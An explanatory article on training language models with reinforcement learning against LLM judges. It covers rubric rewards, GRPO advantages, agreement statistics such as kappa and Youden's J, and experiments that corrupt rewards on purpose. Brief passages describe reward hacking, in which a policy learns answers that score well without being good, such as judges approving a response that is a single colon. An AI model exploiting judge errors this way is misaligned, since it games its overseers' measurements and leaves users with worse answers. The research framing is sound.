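# Do language model judges agree with experts closely enough to train other models?

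## How is a language model trained on another model's verdicts?

A language model produces text one *token* (usually a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that its numerical parameters define. Developers set those parameters in stages. The model first learns to predict a very large body of existing text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, each answer it writes to a training prompt a *rollout*, the score the *reward*, and the scorer the *verifier*.

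In mathematics and programming, the verifier can be an ordinary program that compares a final number with an answer key or runs the submitted code. Such a program can't check most answers in medicine, law, writing or personal advice, so developers increasingly use a second language model, known as a *judge*, as the verifier. Judges make mistakes, and the policy learns from their wrong verdicts as well as their right ones. Whether training improves the answers or only their scores depends on how much error, and what kind, the training can tolerate.

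### One training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, released a set of about 20,000 medical prompts for this kind of training. Each prompt comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt alone. In one prompt, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A textbook formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acid excess), his weight and 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because rapid overcorrection has its own risks.

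The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq over four hours, 4 for explaining why the first correction is only partial, 3 for showing the arithmetic before the reduced dose, 3 for using the patient's own values, and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. An answer loses a point if it gives the full calculated amount without mentioning the danger of overcorrection.

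A training step starts with the policy answering this question several times, typically eight. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), for example, used eight answers per question to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. The answers differ because sampling involves chance. The judge reads the question, one answer and one or more criteria, and marks each criterion met or not met. Code then adds up the weights of the met criteria and divides the sum by the largest possible total, here 22.

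Suppose the eight answers came out as follows. (The rubric is real; the answers are invented.)

| Rollout | Content of the answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Everything on the rubric | 22 each | 1.00 | +1.33 |
| 3 | Right dose, reason and arithmetic; omits the patient's blood values and the meaning of the base deficit | 17 | 0.77 | +0.50 |
| 4 | Right dose and arithmetic; no reason for the partial correction, nothing on the base deficit | 16 | 0.73 | +0.33 |
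| 5 | Explains that the correction must be partial, but names no dose and shows no arithmetic | 14 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 8 | Recommend the full 780 mEq without a warning | 7 each | 0.32 | −1.17 |

The last column holds the number that does the teaching. The commonest training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others to the same prompt, which together form a *group*. The *advantage* of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

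$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rollout's own reward, $\bar{r}$ the mean reward of its group and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The mean here is 14 points and the standard deviation is 6, so a perfect answer, at 22 points, has an advantage of (22 − 14)/6, or 1.33. Rewards on the 0-to-1 scale give the same result, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

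GRPO then changes the policy's parameters to make the tokens of rollouts 1 to 4 more probable and those of rollouts 6 to 8 less probable, in proportion to each rollout's advantage. Rollout 5 scored exactly the mean, so it has no direct effect. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage, so the calculation doesn't identify which sentence raised the score. The effect of particular wording emerges only over many prompts, as wording that tends to accompany high scores gains probability more often than it loses it.

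To keep a single step from changing the policy too much, the algorithm uses clipping, which stops rewarding further movement once an answer's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction since the answer was sampled. Many versions also penalise the policy for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself, though Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained without an effective penalty of this kind. The policy then answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

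*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

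Because the answers are graded on a curve, training depends on whether the judge gets the differences within a group right. A judge that added the same bonus to all eight answers would change nothing, because the mean would rise by the same amount. When all the rollouts in a group receive the same score, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it. The curve also has no absolute standard, so if all eight answers were dangerous, the least dangerous would still gain probability.

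Training requires too many verdicts for a panel of physicians to supply them for every experiment. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues used 120 prompts and 960 answers per step, and planned for about a hundred steps. If each answer is judged on 11.6 criteria, the average per prompt in a sample of their medical questions, a full run needs roughly 1.1 million verdicts.

### Why mathematics and code came first

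Reinforcement learning of this kind became widely popular after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with rewards computed by simple rules. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against a set of test cases. Apart from a small requirement on layout, nothing else about the reasoning affected the reward. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

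DeepSeek chose not to score these problems with neural networks because its researchers had observed that large-scale training against a learned scorer encourages *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good. They did use learned scorers for general requests, where they had no rule to apply, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because training against them for longer could lead to hacking. They named writing as a task for which a dependable scorer is hard to build.

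A program can check a sum against a key, because a sum has one right answer and the program can recognise it in any of its usual forms. Comparing the text with a key isn't enough for open-ended writing. The bicarbonate question has a defensible dose, but a good reply also has to justify the dose and warn about the obvious mistake, and there are hundreds of acceptable ways to phrase both. A legal memorandum may reach a correct conclusion by an argument that would fail in court. Two good short stories on the same theme may have no sentence in common. The quality of advice depends a lot on who is asking.

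A rubric narrows the problem by replacing "Is this a good answer?" with a series of smaller questions, such as whether the reply recommends about 150 mEq over four hours. Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking a mathematics answer is the limiting case, a rubric with a single criterion that a program can mark. With any other rubric, a judge still has to read the answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) varied the judge while holding the rubric fixed and found that this meaningfully changed the trained policy.

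### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A *false positive* is a verdict that accepts a bad answer or marks a criterion as met when it is not. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a common form in medical training called "vacuous credit", in which the judge awards a criterion although the required information or action is missing from the response. Rollout 5, for example, names no dose. If the judge credits it with recommending 150 mEq, its score rises from 14 to 19 and its advantage from 0 to about +0.7. Training now pushes the policy more strongly towards rollout 5 than towards rollouts 3 and 4, which give the right dose. The advantages of rollouts 3 and 4 fall because the group's mean has risen, even though the judge graded both correctly.

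A *false negative* is a verdict that rejects a good answer or marks a criterion as unmet when the answer meets it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, gives the example of a program that compares strings of characters and so may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A medical example would be a judge that rejects rollout 3 for writing "150 mmol" instead of "150 mEq", which is the same quantity for bicarbonate. The answer's score would drop to 12 points and its advantage would fall from +0.5 to about −0.2, so the policy would learn to avoid a correct answer.

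Programs also make both errors. For example, tests that cover too little can pass faulty code. Judges' errors differ from those of programs in degree and possibly in kind.

### A comparison that looks reassuring

Researchers usually describe a judge's quality by its *agreement* with people, the share of verdicts on which the two match. The best-known figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better answer from pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 85% of votes, and the raters agreed with one another on 81%. A standard justification for using judges is now that they agree with people about 80% of the time, as often as people agree with one another.

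Other researchers have corrupted rewards on purpose to see when training fails. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted the test results for a random 30% of groups, and the model scored about two percentage points lower on programming problems. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for 40% of questions and still saw most of the usual gain in mathematics.

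The argument that models can already be trained on judges' verdicts in medicine, law, writing and advice rests on three assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt each. It holds that a judge that agrees with experts 80% of the time gets 20% of its verdicts wrong, and that training still works when 20 to 40% are wrong.

Subtracting the 85% agreement figure from 100 doesn't give an error rate comparable to those in the flip experiments. The 85% covers only votes in which both sides picked a winner. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, agreement fell to 66%. Random guessing would score 50% on the first measure and 33% on the second. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Rollouts in a training group all come from one policy, so many of them are probably close in quality. The flip experiments also count rewards reversed against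 a known truth, whereas a reward built from a dozen rubric verdicts can be wrong by a little or by a lot.

Another assumption is that judges err at random, but their mistakes tend to have causes. When an experimenter reverses rewards at random, nothing in the wording of an answer predicts the reversal, so the policy cannot learn to exploit it. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon, and a policy that happens to produce such a response can learn to repeat it every time. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye themselves caution that the errors of model-based verifiers are neither uniform nor independent. Even in mathematics, researchers dispute how much error training can tolerate. Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), trained on wrong reference answers and found no safe level of error,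 with measurable losses at error rates of 20 to 30%.

The last assumption is that expert opinion is a sound standard. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, so some of the disagreements counted as the judge's errors may be the raters'. A judge can also agree with a standard that is itself mistaken. The bicarbonate rubric was generated from a reference answer by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rather than written by a physician. Even if a judge applied the rubric perfectly, its verdicts would train the policy towards 150 mEq, whether or not a kidney specialist would prescribe that dose.

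## What reward error does an agreement figure imply?

An agreement figure blends false positives with false negatives, and it also depends on how many of the answers were good to begin with. Suppose for now that experts have correctly settled whether each item is good or bad, where an item is either a whole answer or one criterion of a rubric. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad items that the judge accepts, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) the share of good items that it rejects. If a share *s* of the items is truly good, then

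$$\text{agreement} = s(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-s)(1-\text{FPR})$$

An agreement figure gives one equation with two unknown error rates, so very different judges can have the same agreement. Take a test set in which 77% of the items are good. A program that accepts everything agrees with the experts 77% of the time. A lenient judge that rejects 10% of the good items and accepts half of the bad ones reaches 81%. A stricter judge that rejects 18% of the good items and accepts 20% of the bad ones reaches 82%. The lenient judge accepts two and a half times as many bad items as the stricter one, though their agreement figures differ by about one point.

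### Which measures convert into error rates

*Youden's index*, or *J*, separates these judges much better:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

J is 0 for the program that accepts everything, 0.40 for the lenient judge and 0.62 for the strict one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy* that J is the fraction of a true difference in pass rates that a judge will report on average. If one batch of answers has a true pass rate 10 points higher than another, a judge with a J of 0.62 will report an average gap of 6.2 points. Gupta and Joshi note that the reward signal is also multiplied by J when errors are random. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on good items and its accuracy on bad items. It equals (1 + J)/2, so it carries the same information as J on a more familiar scale.

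*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Write *q* for the share of items the judge accepts. Chance agreement is then $sq + (1-s)(1-q)$, and a little algebra gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2s(1-s)\,J}{s(1-q) + q(1-s)}$$

When the judge and the expert accept the same share of items (*q* = *s*), the other terms cancel and kappa equals J. Otherwise the two can differ. Kappa also changes with the mix of items, even if the judge's error rates don't. A judge that errs on 10% of good items and 10% of bad ones always has 90% agreement and a J of 0.80, but its kappa is 0.80 when half the items are good and only 0.43 when 95% are. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to test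 sets in which one outcome dominates and to raters who favour one answer.

The *F1 score* for good items is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by that doubled number plus the total number of errors. It doesn't count bad items that the judge correctly rejects, so the program that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.87. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 for good items with the F1 for bad ones, so it does count correct rejections, but it still depends on *s*. Neither score converts directly into an error rate. Plesner and colleagues, who compare judges by F1, warn that 1 − F1 is not the probability of a wrong verdict.

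*Correlation* between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts behaves much like kappa and also equals J when *q* = *s*. Correlation between numerical scores isn't based on counts of verdicts, and a judge that marks every answer 20 points too high still correlates perfectly with the expert.

| Judge, with 77% of items good | FNR | FPR | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
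| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.00 | 77% | 0 | 0.44 | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.10 | 0.50 | 81% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Strict | 0.18 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.54 | 0.77 | 81% | 0.62 |

Calculating both error rates requires the agreement, *s* and *q*. The share of items that both judge and expert accept is (agreement + *s* + *q* − 1)/2, and subtraction gives the rest of the table of verdicts. J alone gives only the sum of the two rates.

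The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable answers. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), F1 and macro-F1 were all higher for the second judge, even though it missed more violations, because most of the answers were acceptable. Youden's J, the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged, was higher for the first judge (0.61 against 0.49). The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which ranks judges the same way as J, for comparing models, where both kinds of error distort the result. A developer choosing a judge for training may care more about one kind of error, and then needs both rates.

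J does not depend on the share of good items, but it does depend on how hard the items are to judge. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on single criteria from instruction-following tasks, such as whether a text has the format of a travelogue video script. They had four models judge every criterion and discarded those on which all four immediately agreed. They split the rest into an "easy" set, where the four agreed after a closer look, and a "hard" set, where they still disagreed. Across 12 judges, balanced accuracy on the hard set ranged from 55.65% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for OpenAI's o3, or a J of 0.11 to 0.70. GPT-4o's J fell from 0.69 on the easy set to 0.12 on the hard one.

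Both ends of that range are somewhat unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the low end, was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the hard set, and any model tends to do badly on items chosen because it disagreed with its peers. o3, at the high end, was one of the two models whose joint verdict served as the answer key, which may have raised its score, although DeepSeek-R1, the other model, scored only 73.55%. Two human annotators who checked 160 items from both sets matched the key on 85% of them. The hard-set scores therefore measure agreement with an imperfect key on contested verdicts, and most verdicts in a training run are probably easier.

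### When the expert is wrong too

Some of the disagreements counted as a judge's errors are the expert's mistakes. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) notes that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

Suppose the judge and the expert err independently. Once the true status of an item is fixed, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Their verdicts then resemble each other only because both resemble the truth, and each rater's errors weaken the link:

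$$\kappa_{\text{judge, expert}} = J_{\text{judge}} \times J_{\text{expert}}$$

This holds exactly if the share of items each rater accepts equals the true share of good items. The simplest such case has equal numbers of good and bad items, and raters who accept bad items as often as they reject good ones.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, reports that two experts marked the same answers with a kappa of about 0.59, and that the best judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with those experts. If the two experts are equally good, each has a J of √0.59, or 0.77. The judge's J is then 0.60 divided by 0.77, or nearly 0.79 with the unrounded figures. If good and bad items are equally common, a J of 0.79 means an error rate of about 11%. Treating the expert as infallible would have given 20%.

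The 11% depends on the share of criteria that are truly met. If that share were 77%, the raters accepted the same share, and J were 0.79, the judge would err on about 8% of verdicts overall. It would accept 16% of unmet criteria and reject 5% of met ones.

The calculation also assumes that the experts are equally good, which can't be tested with these data. Walter and Irwig count five unknowns for two raters (two error rates each, plus *s*), but the table of their joint verdicts has only three independent numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so the error rates can be estimated without knowing the truth about any item.

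Their example is a set of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Any two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the men, but under the fitted model they missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. Agreement was high because only about 5% of the men had the condition, and the readers could agree about nearly all the rest. The kappa between the first and third readers, calculated from the published counts, is 0.59, similar to that of the PRBench experts, and the product of the two readers' J values is 0.56. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points on the share of missed cases.

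*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a matching correction for language model judges. It calculates the judge's true error rates from the joint verdicts of the judge and the humans, provided that the human error rates are known and the humans do better or worse than chance. This correction too requires the errors to be independent.

The weak point in inferring error from agreement is the assumption that judge and expert err independently. Some items may mislead both, perhaps because a fluent and confident answer hides a mistake. If a tenth of the items do so, and the two raters err independently and equally often on the rest, a kappa of 0.60 still means 80% agreement when the two labels are equally common. But each rater then errs on about 21% of all items, rather than the 11% expected if all errors were independent. If the same items also mislead a second expert, the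 kappa between experts will be much the same as before, so the agreement figures won't reveal the shared errors. Errors that experts share only with one another, say from a common textbook, make the experts look better than they are and the judge worse.

Without the assumption, an agreement figure implies very little about error rates. If two raters disagree on 20% of verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 20% and can't differ by more than 20 points. They could also both be wrong on any share of the verdicts they agree on.

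Adding more language models as extra raters is a poor remedy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that judges share pretraining data, model families and later training, so their errors may not be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap on about 1,000 items with known labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Consensus can still be useful. When the four models in Pan and colleagues' pilot study agreed unanimously, they matched human labels 96.6% of the time.

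Some questions may have no true answer. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* explains that medical statisticians call agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement between two raters "reliability". Without a gold standard, only reliability can be measured. Suppose that for every pair of short stories, 70% of readers prefer one and 30% the other. Two readers picked at random agree 58% of the time. A judge that always chooses the majority's favourite agrees with a random reader 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. That is 12 points above the rate between readers, but the judge's choices are no better than anyone else's, and the 30% of readers who disagree with it have made no mistake.

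If the majority prefers the first story as often as the second, kappa is 0.16 between readers and 0.40 between judge and reader, and the correction gives the judge a J of exactly 1. This correctly measures how well the judge predicts majority preference. A developer has to decide separately whether the policy should learn majority preference.

### From verdicts to rewards

A rubric reward adds up many verdicts, so errors on single criteria partly average out. How much they average out depends on how different the rollouts are.

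Take a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, and a judge that gets each verdict wrong 20% of the time, independently and in both directions. Its J is 0.60. Now compare two rollouts that are alike except that one meets *d* more criteria than the other. On average the judge reports a gap of 0.6*d*. Each verdict adds random variation with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and the comparison involves 20 verdicts, so the standard deviation of the reported gap is √(20 × 0.16), or 1.79 criteria. If the reported gap roughly follows a normal distribution, the chance of ranking the better rollout higher is

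$$P(\text{correct order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.6\,d}{1.79}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a tie counts as half a success. The judge ranks the pair correctly about 63% of the time when the rollouts differ on one criterion, 75% when they differ on two and 95% when they differ on five.

All ten criteria add noise, but only the ones on which the rollouts differ add signal. If the rubric had 30 criteria and the rollouts still differed on two, the 75% would fall to 65%.

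Unequal weights also affect the reward error. With the same 20% error on the sodium bicarbonate rubric, the judge would rank a perfect answer (22 points) above one that recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning (7 points) about 95% of the time. It would rank rollout 3 (17 points) above rollout 4 (16 points) only 54% of the time. Plesner and colleagues argue more generally that an unweighted F1 over criteria doesn't show whether the weighted rewards give competing answers the right relative advantages.

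In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to mark groups of rollouts on each criterion for medical, scientific and general prompts. The model gave every rollout in a group the same verdict on 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy. If the judge made independent errors 20% of the time, eight rollouts that all met a criterion would all be marked as meeting it only about 17% of the time. So the judge's errors must either be much rarer than 20% or repeat across a group. A mistake repeated on all eight rollouts cancels out of the advantages, so the policy learns nothing from that criterion, but the ranking on the other criteria is unaffected.

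Even a small amount of inconsistency can reorder answers, though. Yazdani and colleagues had the judge mark the same answers three times. Any two passes agreed on about 95% of all verdicts, and on 89% of verdicts for criteria that the policy met in some rollouts and missed in others. Among pairs of rollouts that received different rewards, the order held across the repeat markings for 78% of pairs on medical questions, 71% on science questions and 64% on a second science set. These figures measure only the judge's disagreement with itself, so they miss any error it repeats on every pass.

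They also corrupted verdicts and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting advantages and the originals, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. At 10% corruption, concentrated on 30% of the criteria, the similarity for medical questions was 0.69. At 20% it was 0.50.

### Why pooled figures flatter a judge

Researchers usually calculate agreement over a pool of verdicts on responses to many prompts, often written by several models. GRPO compares only rollouts that one policy generates for the same prompt, so a judge can agree very closely with experts across the pool and still be useless for training.

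Suppose, as an extreme case, that the policy answers half the prompts correctly 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A judge that accepts every answer to the easy prompts and rejects every answer to the hard ones will have 95% agreement and a J of 0.90. But all the rollouts in a prompt's group receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing.

Yazdani and colleagues built something close to this judge by training a small network to predict GPT-5.5's verdicts from the prompt and the criterion, without the answer. Given one criterion marked as met and another marked as unmet, drawn from the whole pool, the network rated the met one as more likely to be met 74% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. This was possible because some criteria are easier to satisfy than others. When the comparison was between different answers on the same criterion, the network scored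 exactly 50%. Some of the agreement in any pooled figure may come from these differences in difficulty between criteria. This includes the PRBench kappas, which pool the marks for two models' answers to 101 tasks.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after each prompt's average was removed. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the agreement was mostly about which prompts had attracted good answers. By a standard decomposition, agreement about answers to the same prompt accounts for only about an eighth of the 0.47. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four captured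 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

Those four answers came from models of two sizes with different instructions, so they may be easier to tell apart than eight rollouts from a single policy. Rubric rewards have a similar structure. Yazdani and colleagues found that, in groups of eight, only 16% of the variance in medical rewards and 18% in science rewards was between answers to the same prompt.

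Thompson and Walter (1988) advised medical researchers to measure the reliability of a rating in a population like the one where they intend to use it. For a judge that will supply training rewards, that population is groups of rollouts from the policy being trained, and these will change as the policy improves.

Some of the weakness Landesberg found came from having GPT-5 score each answer separately, which hid differences it could evidently detect. GPT-5 could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two-thirds of the pairs ended in a tie. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. A few hundred of those pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both the 21% and the 61%, but the comparison used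 the same pairs for both methods.

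## How much random error can training survive?

Training can tolerate a lot of random error, as long as good answers still earn more reward on average than bad ones. An error is random here if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually good or bad. How much these errors harm training depends on the model, the length of training and whether they affect whole groups of answers or single ones. The most reassuring figures are for errors that affect whole groups, but a judge is unlikely to make errors of that kind.

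### Why J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when the verifier errs at random. Take one prompt, and let *b* be the probability that the policy answers it badly. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A good answer earns 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a bad answer earns 1 with probability FPR. The average rewards of good and bad answers therefore differ by

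$$(1-\text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = J$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves this difference alone, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. On average, a good answer's advantage exceeds a bad answer's by

$$A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = 1-\text{FNR}-Jb$$

where *q* is the share of all answers that the verifier rewards. Suppose half the answers are bad and the verifier errs on 20% of each kind. Then J is 0.6, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 1.2. With a perfect verifier it would be 2.

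The next step is to find how this gap moves the policy. Let a single adjustable number *z* control *b* through the logistic function, so that raising *z* makes bad answers more likely. A training step changes *z* in proportion to an average over the sampled answers. Each answer contributes its advantage times the rate at which its log-probability rises with *z*, which is 1 − *b* for a bad answer and −*b* for a good one. Bad answers turn up with probability *b* and good ones with probability 1 − *b*, so the average is

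$$b(1-b)\,(A_{\text{bad}} - A_{\text{good}}) = -\,b(1-b)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A small change in *z* changes *b* by *b*(1 − *b*) times as much. With η as the learning rate, this gives

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2$$

Every term on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of training. Bad answers become steadily rarer if J is above 0 and come to dominate if J is below 0. If J is 0, training has no tendency either way. Rad and colleagues also show that the direction still depends only on J when the policy can be right or wrong in many different ways.

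They summarise the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps. That estimate is optimistic, because noise also changes σ. The speed of learning relative to a perfect verifier is J × σ(clean)/σ(noisy). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) also derive this ratio in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. For the verifier that errs 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.6 when half the answers are bad, and 0.31 when only 5% are bad or only 5% are good. So noise slows learning the most on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and the last few points of improvement are especially slow.

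### When noise changes the end point too

The derivation assumes that the policy sometimes produces a good answer. If *b* is exactly 1, there is no good answer to reinforce, and even a perfect verifier can't help. The derivation also assumes small steps and works with averages. A real group of eight rollouts adds sampling noise, which shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the group size.

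A more consequential assumption is that nothing limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Many developers penalise drift from an earlier copy of the policy (a *KL penalty*). Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy stops closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues similarly prove that GRPO still improves the policy, but random error strictly lowers the accuracy that training converges to, so extra training can't recover the difference.

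Even without a penalty, training stops when the budget runs out, so a policy that would need five times as many steps to reach the same accuracy ends up worse.

### The law on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python problems. They ran the code to get the true verdict on each answer, then flipped each verdict independently at chosen rates. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

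| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

Training switched from improving the model to harming it at the point the formula predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems. The experiment is weaker evidence for "rate, not fate", because accuracy in the noisy runs was still rising when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and the paper does not settle what level it would have reached.

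Of the two rows with a J of 0.3, the one with false positives scored 1.4 points lower. The paper connects this to its formulas for the late stage of training, but those imply the opposite, since in them late learning is fastest when there are no false negatives. The gap J/σ at the start of training explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, it is 1.56 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives, against 2.99 for a perfect verifier. When most answers are bad, a 70% false positive rate rewards many bad answers in each group, while a 70% false negative rate leaves few rewards but gives them only to good answers.

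This calculation treats all the problems as equally hard, which they aren't, but it suggests that neither kind of random error is always worse. If 87.2% of the answers were good instead of 12.8%, the sizes of the two gaps would swap, and false negatives would slow learning more than false positives.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

The claim that training tolerates 40% wrong rewards comes from a May 2025 paper by Lv and colleagues. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored about 5% before training. Its score peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the rewards reversed. Training collapsed when 50% were reversed.

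The result didn't hold for every model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 0 when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Lv and colleagues conclude that models tolerate wrong rewards mainly when they already reason well.

The flips were per question rather than per answer. Whenever a question came up for reversal, all four answers to it had their rewards reversed together. The algebra shows why this is a gentle kind of error. Reversing a whole group turns each reward *r* into 1 − *r*, and the group's mean $\bar{r}$ into 1 − $\bar{r}$. Every answer's distance from the mean changes sign, the standard deviation stays the same, and each advantage *A* becomes exactly −*A*. If this happens to a share *p* of groups, the average advantage is

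$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

The average push still points the right way for any *p* below one half. At 40% it is a fifth as strong as with correct rewards, and at 50% it vanishes. (Lv and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization rather than GRPO, so the formula describes their runs only loosely.)

Here 1 − 2*p* equals J, because both error rates are *p*. But flipping answers individually does extra harm, because it usually increases σ, which shrinks the advantages further, and it scrambles the order of answers within the group. For example, eight correct answers tie when their rewards are correct, so the policy learns nothing from them. They still tie if the whole group is flipped. But if each answer has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one flip will occur in 57% of such groups. When exactly one answer is flipped, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38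 each. These errors average out over many groups, but each one moves the policy at random.

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips on single answers to slow convergence without much affecting final performance, but later experiments suggest otherwise.

### Whole groups, single answers and single tests

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of error on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The first reverses every test result for every answer in a group, as Lv and colleagues did. The second reverses the result of one test for the whole group. The third reverses all the results for a single answer, and the fourth decides independently whether to reverse each result for each answer. The score is the average share of tests passed, with a deduction for answers without a code block.

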